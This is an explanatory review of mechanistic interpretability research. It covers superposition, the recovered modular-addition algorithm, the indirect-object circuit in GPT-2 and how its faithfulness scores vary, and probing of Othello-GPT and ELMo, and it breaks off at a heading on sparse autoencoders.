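# Do Neural Network Weights Encode Meaningful Structure? The Evidence from Mechanistic Interpretability and What Remains Unexplained

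## What the claim means and what would count as showing it

A neural network is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Nobody writes the resulting computation by hand, and people can train a network without knowing how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Its founding claim is that the trained weights contain parts with specific jobs, and that a person can learn what those jobs are.

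In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the claim its modern form. They had spent thousands of hours studying individual units of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and reported that one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights". They called their claims speculative and acknowledged that many researchers were deeply sceptical. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) extended this work to language models and likened it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They started with models of at most two layers and wrote that fully reverse-engineering large ones was still a very long way off. Researchers have since become less ambitious. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was turning to more practical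 problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks completely.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which predict what comes next in a text. A fixed procedure cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector (a list of numbers), which is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running sum. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its input, then adds its output to the stream, so whatever one layer adds stays there for later layers unless something cancels it. Elhage and colleagues put the stream's width at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

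Two kinds of layer alternate. One kind, the attention layer, contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token position to another. One set of weights in a head determines which earlier tokens it draws on, and a separate set determines what it copies from them. In "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, a head at "cabinet" might copy from "keys" the information that the subject is plural.

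An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time, and its hidden units are called neurons. Each neuron uses a nonlinear function to compute a single number, its activation, from the residual stream. The simplest such function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. This is why Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat each neuron as a push in a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the context. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

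After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69 nats. At one in a hundred it is 4.6 nats, and at certainty it is zero.

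### Weights and activations

The neuron uses both kinds of number inside a network, weights and activations. It adds a vector of weights, which stay fixed after training, multiplied by an activation, which changes with every input.

The purest kind of claim about weights can be checked without running the model on any input. Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with every layer removed, leaving only the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and the matrix that turns vectors into scores. Multiplying the two gives a table of the scores the model assigns to every possible next token after each token. Training pushes this table towards the statistics of which token follows which, so the entry from "Barack" to "Obama" should be high.

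The weights become much harder to read once the layers are put back. Nonlinear functions then sit between the matrices, and the residual stream has no preferred axes. Rotating the stream, and every matrix that connects to it to match, would change the entries in those matrices entirely but leave the model's behaviour identical, so a single entry means nothing on its own. Weights also far outnumber activations. With a stream of 4,096 dimensions and 16,384 neurons, each matrix in an MLP layer holds 67 million weights, while a token produces only 16,384 neuron activations there. Activations are also easier to interpret, because a researcher can look at the text that produced them.

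Most papers study activations, even when they state their conclusions about "what the weights encode". Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count this as a weakness of the field, which has paid little attention to how weights compute the structure that appears in activations. Activations depend on both the weights and the data. Suppose a network receives the day's temperature and the day's ice-cream sales, and processes them separately. Its activations will show a correlation between the two because they are correlated in the data, even though the weights make no use of that correlation. Drawing a conclusion about the weights from a pattern in the activations therefore requires a further argument.

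### Features, circuits and superposition

Researchers hope to find features in a network, but nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three. The first is any function of the input, which would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second is any property that humans understand, which would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model learns before chemists do. The paper tentatively settles on the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledges that this is slightly circular. In practice the word means a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations.

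A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of a computation. Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that detects cars and traced it back to earlier units that detect windows and wheels. The window units excite it from the top of its field of view, and the wheel units excite it from the bottom. This term is imprecise too, and *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the field still cannot say exactly where one circuit ends and another begins.

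The assumption that features are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W₁ is the direction of feature 1, x₁ is the strength with which it is present, and so on. The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Sharkey and colleagues separate a weak version, that networks represent some concepts this way, from a strong version, that they represent all concepts this way. The weak version has a good deal of support, but the strong version is false for at least some models. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* gives the counterexample of language models that arrange the days of the week around a circle and use the circle to do arithmetic on days.

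Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated features. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between features, and a reader cannot tell from its value alone which of them matter.

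The leading explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Observing polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition, because a network with few features would also have them if its features lay at an angle to its neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now disputes that superposition explains polysemanticity in InceptionV1, but the theory shaped most of the field's tools, especially the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate activations into a larger set of features.

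A small case shows how overlapping directions can work at all. Take three features and only two dimensions, and point the features 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−½, √3/2), W₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

A feature is read back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, then applying a ReLU. The dot product of any two different directions is −½, so each active feature interferes with the other two by lowering their readings by half its strength.

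| Active features (strength 1 each) | Stored vector | Raw readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the overlapping scheme recovers it perfectly, because the ReLU removes the negative interference. It recovers two active features at half strength, and three cancel completely. Whether it works better than giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third therefore depends on how often features coincide. If each is active 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide on only 0.7 percent of inputs, and the expected squared error is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for dropping one. If each is active half the time, dropping one is better, with an error of 0.50 compared with 0.56 for the overlapping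 scheme.

Elhage and colleagues also defined the number of dimensions a feature gets as the squared length of its vector, divided by the sum of the squared overlaps between its direction and every feature's vector, including its own. For the three features here, that is 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds of a dimension each, which adds up to the two dimensions available. When they trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions, the networks kept only the two most important features when features were dense, stored four in opposed pairs when each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, and arranged all five in a pentagon at 90 percent. Spaces with many dimensions can hold far more features than dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The experiments prove that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues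 said it was very unclear how much of it happens in real language models.

### Three claims and their rivals

Someone who writes that a network "encodes" grammatical number may mean one of three things. In the earlier example, "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is".

The weakest reading of the claim is that the information is present in the activations. In "the keys to the cabinet", for example, one can tell from the activations at "cabinet" that the subject is plural. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from activations. A probe's success may reveal very little about what the network learned in training, because a network with random weights still carries its input forward in scrambled form, and a probe can detect the plural from that. The same concern applies to methods that find features and then grade how well a verbal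 label fits each one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such grades fail to separate trained networks from random ones.

A stronger reading is that the model uses the information. Probing alone can't show this, because a flexible probe can compute the plural from the identity of the word "keys", and even a very simple one can pick up a trace that every later layer ignores. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene by changing only the part of the activations that supposedly carries number and checking whether the model switches from "are" to "is". This is much better evidence, but it can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that an edit can have exactly the intended effect on the output while working through a different pathway from the one the researcher had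 in mind.

The strongest claim is that an account of the information explains what the model does. For example, the account might be that one head fetches number from the subject and certain neurons turn it into a preference for plural verbs. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for this kind of understanding. It must let us predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some practical goal with the network. An account based on twenty simple sentences may fit those sentences but fail on questions, lists or quoted speech. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) likewise distinguishes explaining a model's behaviour on one example from being able to reason about the model more broadly.

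The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are an early example of how much work it takes to support the strongest claim. Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence that these units detect curves. Images optimised to excite the units show curves, as do the photographs that excite them most. The units respond to synthetic curves at the expected angles, and as a picture rotates, one unit stops firing and the unit for the next orientation starts. The weights leading into the units lie along the shape of a curve, and later units use them to detect circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers used their understanding of the algorithm to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. A wrong theory would be least likely to pass this last test. Even so, the researchers could not explain many of the smaller weights or rule out rare cases where something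 else activates the units. These gaps remained even though curve detectors are near the input of an image model, where one would expect things to be simplest.

### Yardsticks

Four measures recur in this literature, and they can give very different impressions of the same result.

Variance explained measures how well a method rebuilds activations from simpler parts. It is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the total squared variation of the activations around their mean. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the method does no better than always guessing the mean. The measure weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may have little to do with how much that direction matters to the model's output. If one direction carries 99 percent of the variance and the model's answer depends on the other 1 percent, a reconstruction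 can score 0.99 while omitting the information that determines the answer.

The increase in loss comes closer to measuring what the model does. The researcher replaces the real activations with the reconstruction, or deletes the parts that the account treats as unimportant, then runs the rest of the model and records how much worse its predictions become. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), as summarised in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), reports that keeping only the most active 7.8 percent of neurons in the tested parts of one model raised the loss by 2.9 percent. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that would be an increase of 0.058 nats, or a drop of about 6 percent in the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token. Because the loss is an average over ordinary text, a model could lose a rare ability with almost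 no change in its loss.

Pretraining compute recovered is a way of checking whether a rise in loss of a few percent is really small. Pretraining is the long first phase of training on general text, and each further improvement in prediction takes more compute as it goes on. The measure is the share of the original pretraining compute that would have produced a model as good as the one with the reconstruction inserted. Suppose a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss 12 percent higher. If loss follows a smooth curve of that steepness, a reconstruction that raises loss by only 2.9 percent recovers 56 percent of the compute. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, and its loss matched that of a model with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

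Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model actually performs. There is no agreed formula for it, and good scores on the other three do not guarantee it. Two pupils may both answer 12 × 13 correctly, one from memory and one by long multiplication. A teacher who sees only the answers cannot tell which pupil used which method, but asking for 112 × 13 might reveal it. Researchers test faithfulness similarly, by trying new inputs or changing the network's internals and looking for cases where the model does not behave as the explanation predicts.

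## Small models whose algorithm has been recovered

The explanation of the curve detectors does not cover many of their small weights. Researchers have come closer to a complete explanation of tiny networks that do arithmetic, because the right answers are all known and the network can be run on every possible input. The standard example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 with a modulus of 12.

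In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113. They gave it 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly but failed on most of the rest, as expected if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Memorisation can't explain correct answers to sums the network never saw, so it must have learned a general method.

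### Addition as rotation

The method treats each number as an angle. Let w = 2πk/P, where P is the modulus and the frequency k is a whole number. The computation has four steps.

1. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b likewise. Each number becomes a point on a circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
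3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right remainder.
4. The network does all this at several frequencies in parallel and adds up the scores.

Take 3 + 5 with a modulus of 7, where the answer is 1. At frequency 1, each unit is worth 51.4 degrees, so 3 becomes the point (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97). The identities give a cosine of (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62 and a sine of 0.78, and (0.62, 0.78) is exactly where the number 1 sits on the circle. The scores for the seven candidates are:

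| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The second frequency helps because its highest-scoring wrong answers are different, so adding it widens the right answer's margin from 0.38 to 1.60. With a modulus of 113, a single circle would be very fragile, since the nearest wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nobody designed or expected this method. Sharkey and colleagues cite it as a case where a network solved a simple problem in a way that researchers understood only in retrospect.

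### The evidence for the algorithm

Some of the evidence comes from the weights alone. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding matrix. They found waves of notable size at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the rest of the network used five of those six. The matrix that maps the neurons to the output scores has 57,856 entries. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine at each of the five frequencies, reproduce it with an error below 0.55 percent of its overall size, which would be hard to get by chance.

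The activations fit the algorithm too. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85 percent of the variance in activation. The network produces about 1.4 million output scores across all inputs and candidate answers. Five cosine terms, each with one fitted coefficient, explain 95 percent of the variance in those scores.

To show that the network uses these waves, the researchers performed ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network to see what changes. Removing the ten wave directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. Removing everything except those ten directions halved the loss. This improvement has no practical value because the loss was already so close to zero, but it suggests that the activations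 outside those directions were mostly noise.

Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers detect progress that the accuracy curves did not show. At different points in training, they measured how much deleting the five frequencies raised the loss on the training examples. This effect began to grow after about 1,400 passes through the data, so the network was already coming to depend on the algorithm some 8,000 passes before its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, removed the memorised answers that had been masking the algorithm. Still, the researchers could not predict when the jump would happen, and 79 neurons did not fit their formula well.

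*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one after another, and confirms by editing the weights that the network's accuracy depends on the frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, such as combining permutations.

### The clock and the pizza

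Step 2 requires multiplying numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. An attention layer can do this because it multiplies what it copies by attention weights that also depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition with a modulus of 59 and removed this ability from some of them by holding the attention weights constant, so that the MLP layer received only a sum of the two embeddings. The networks with constant attention weights still learned to add.

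Zhong and colleagues called the original algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. This lies in the direction of half the total angle, or exactly opposite, and a combination of absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, doubles the angle and removes the ambiguity. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

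which is the Clock's score multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre. With a modulus of 7 and frequency 1, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all have the answer 1, but the multipliers are 1, 0.62 and 0.22. The points for 2 and 6 are nearly opposite each other, so their midpoint falls close to the centre, where the slices of the pizza are hard to tell apart. Other frequencies have to make up for it.

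The researchers could tell the algorithms apart by their outputs. When they kept only one circle in the embeddings of a constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores, while the Clock formula explained 75 percent. Someone who had considered only the Clock might well have taken 75 percent for a partial success. Many networks fit neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that passed the paper's test for circles, as did between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers.

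Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the claim that similar networks learn different algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza. They trained hundreds of networks, grouped the neurons by frequency, and studied the values entering the ReLU in each group. In a Clock network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' repository, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variance in such a group, and the points filled a disc, as in a Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise proposes a single abstract algorithm behind all these architectures.

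The correction changes the account of how the network combines the two numbers, but not the account of the circular embeddings or the final readout. Even for that step, it may not be final. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the correct answer's score depends on the gap between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means less dependence. Their constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85, so the two behave differently at the output. After three years of work on one of the simplest tasks in the field, researchers agree on the outline of the algorithm but are still revising their account of the combining step.

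### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to grade explanations of a network without relying on a researcher's judgement. The explanation is used to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Running the network on every input also proves a bound, and requires no understanding of the network, but that proof is very long. A shorter proof has to skip cases, and the explanation has to show why skipping them is safe. Wherever it doesn't, the proof must assume the worst case.

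Their networks read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head and no MLP layer. From the weights, the researchers worked out that the head's attention to a number grows about 3.4-fold for each unit of size, so 41 gets 3.4 times as much attention as 40, and that the head then copies what it attends to. They tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Four of them show the trade-off:

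| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every triple, using more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about one four-millionth of the computation of the first. It works because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies, so if the network is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on mixtures of them. The third proof also uses the fact that the head's attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number it attends to.

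The refinement that separates the last two rows shows how understanding a network can tighten a bound. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on y. The first is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, and the second is the reverse. The sum is always 10, but a proof that saves computation by taking the worst case of each term separately guarantees only 0, because it lets y be 1 and 2 at once. Someone who knows that the second term depends almost only on y can add its average for each y to the first term before taking the worst case, which recovers most of the 10. Across the 151 networks, the guarantee tended to be tighter where the simplified description of attention was closer to the real weights, even for proofs of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly because it rewards accuracy and simplicity together.

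This approach faces a serious obstacle on bigger networks. The matrix that governs attention is a product of several others, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each of those separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, some networks will be reliable for reasons that nobody can write down briefly. Errors also have far more opportunities to combine in a model with dozens of layers.

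### A circuit in a language model

The networks above each did one artificial task. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned from ordinary text and has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 such prompts. The average lead was 3.56 logits, where a logit is the score before conversion to a probability. A lead of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

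A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries out this rule, and sorted the heads into seven classes.

| Class of head | Position where it acts | Position it attends to | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
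| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name has occurred already, and where |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | Produces the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Copies the name and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
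| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | Takes over the copying if the name movers fail |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. They ran the model on one sentence but replaced the values passing along a single route, such as from one head to the output, with those the head had produced on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the right name's lead shrank, the route mattered. They also checked some roles against the weights. When they passed a name through the copying weights of a name mover and then through the output matrix, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with under 20 percent for an average head. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find the negative name movers, and speculate that these heads make the model less confident because training penalizes confident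 mistakes heavily.

To test the circuit as a whole, they overwrote every head outside it with that head's average activation on sentences containing three different names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. The lead fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit had a faithfulness score of 87 percent.

The circuit did less well in two further tests. Disabling all the name movers at once reduced the lead by only 5 percent, because the backup heads took over. The researchers then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The worst set they found produced a gap of 3.09 logits, almost as large as the original lead, which suggests that GPT-2 has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The explanation also omits the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task when every MLP layer after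 the first is removed.

The explanation did lead to one successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23.4 percent, whereas with an extra mention of John the rate was 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

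### What a circuit's score measures

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the same circuit using different methods of removing the rest of the model. The 87 percent figure depends on overwriting whole heads. When they instead overwrote individual connections between heads, which fits the hypothesis better, the median score was well over 100 percent, meaning the circuit favored the right name by a larger margin than the full model did.

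The score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's leads on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the leads first gives 1.75 for the circuit and 2.05 for the model, or 85 percent. Taking the percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 500 percent, which average to 288 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit and the model can disagree on many sentences even when the average score is good.

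Miller and colleagues show that whether a connection seems to belong to a circuit can depend on how it is tested, even when the model's algorithm is known. They studied tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had written from a known program. In one of them, a certain connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection seems irrelevant when it is overwritten with values from another input, because nothing changes, but essential when it is overwritten with zeros, because the program breaks. Both results are correct, and they differ because the tests measure different things, not because of measurement error. In GPT-2, using zeros tests for everything needed to produce "Mary", including whatever makes the model predict a name next, while using averages leaves that in place and tests only the choice between names.

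Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether circuits also reproduce a model's mistakes. When the other heads were replaced with averages, the IOI circuit matched 99.5 percent of GPT-2's right answers but only 15 percent of its wrong ones. On most sentences where GPT-2 goes wrong, the circuit gets the answer right, which makes it a poor explanation of GPT-2 even though it performs the task well.

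In a follow-up on 26,000 new sentences, Zhang and colleagues restored 63 combinations of head and position that the circuit had omitted. The share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14 to 75 percent, while the share of right answers it reproduced fell by 0.4 percentage points. Some of the restored heads carried information about the object being given, which has no role in the original account. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, replacing what those heads read from a word such as "bone" with what they would have read from "snack" was enough to restore the right name. The circuit was therefore incomplete in a way that its faithfulness score did not reveal, but careful work could fill in much of what was missing.

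### From small models to large ones

The modular addition result shows that training can produce weights that encode an algorithm a person can write down and check. It is only weak evidence of how often this happens in language models. Fourier analysis worked because the task is periodic and the network had nothing else to learn. The researchers could also test all 12,769 inputs, whereas GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows more than a billion billion four-token sequences. Small cases can still show that a method is unreliable. If a wrong formula explains 75 percent of the variance in a one-layer network, or the score of a known circuit depends on how it is measured, there is no reason to expect those problems to go away in a larger model.

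Attempts to extend circuit findings to larger models have had mixed results. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of them attended to neither name. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) cites earlier work that found circuits in larger models to be denser and harder to isolate. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai recovered several of the IOI mechanisms in GPT-2 small by splitting up its weight matrices. They have also run this method on single matrices of much larger models.

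*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses the IOI task in models as large as Llama-3.1-8B to test whether a circuit found on one form of sentence works on others. In one comparison, a circuit found on sentences like the Mary and John example scored 0.87 on that form but 0.54 when the first two names were swapped. A circuit found on the swapped form scored at least 0.93 on both. The choice of examples can therefore determine whether a researcher finds a general mechanism or one tied to a particular word order.

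Zhang and colleagues also tested circuits for multiple-choice science questions in newer models. In Gemma-2 2B, a circuit with 1 percent of the model's connections reproduced 80 percent of its right answers and 54 percent of its wrong ones on the harder question set. This gap arises partly because wrong answers tend to be close calls, which any disturbance can flip. When the researchers compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, several of the gaps on these questions shrank, and the gap reversed in one Llama-3.1 8B circuit. On the IOI task in GPT-2, a gap remained for every circuit they tested.

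## Reading meaning from activations

Researchers studied the IOI circuit by picking one narrow task and overwriting parts of the model to see which ones mattered. It takes less work to run the model normally and look for meaningful information in its activations.

### Probes and the Othello board

The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. It multiplies an activation vector x by a matrix W to get a score for each possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities:

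p(x) = softmax(Wx)

A researcher collects activations from inputs where the right answer is known and adjusts W until the probe gives those answers. The model's own weights stay fixed. A probe can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy should be measured on held-out examples, which were not used to adjust W.

The best-known case is Othello-GPT. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs and flipping the ones they trap. Each token named the square where a player moved. The model never saw a board or the rules, but after training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because when the researchers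 trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with one particular opening move, its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

To test whether the model represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47 percent. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 percent, not much better than the 27 to 29 percent they had on an untrained copy with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent on the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

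The second half of that conclusion was wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model does represent the board linearly, but as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Suppose the value along one direction in the activations is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. On black's turns, +1 means a black disc, and on white's turns it means a white one. A linear probe that uses this direction to detect black discs will be right on one player's turns and wrong on the other's, whereas a nonlinear probe can account for whose turn it is. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher described the information differently from how the network represents it.

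The basic finding has held up in other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

### Checking that the probe is not doing the work

A flexible probe may rely only on the word's identity, as in the "keys" example. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. The language model can't have learned these labels from text, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

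They tested the idea on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the largest can memorise arbitrary labels almost as well as it can identify real parts of speech, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Selectivity can also change which layer looks most informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 and 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0). The first layer's small lead may only mean that individual words are easier to identify from it.

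*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks do not resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible strategy is to memorise each word's label. The control therefore detects memorisation but may miss other shortcuts.

The more recent *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. To control for this most likely shortcut, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on the shuffled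 labels. All 50 real probes beat their shuffled counterparts, so position alone can't explain their performance. The average margin was 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

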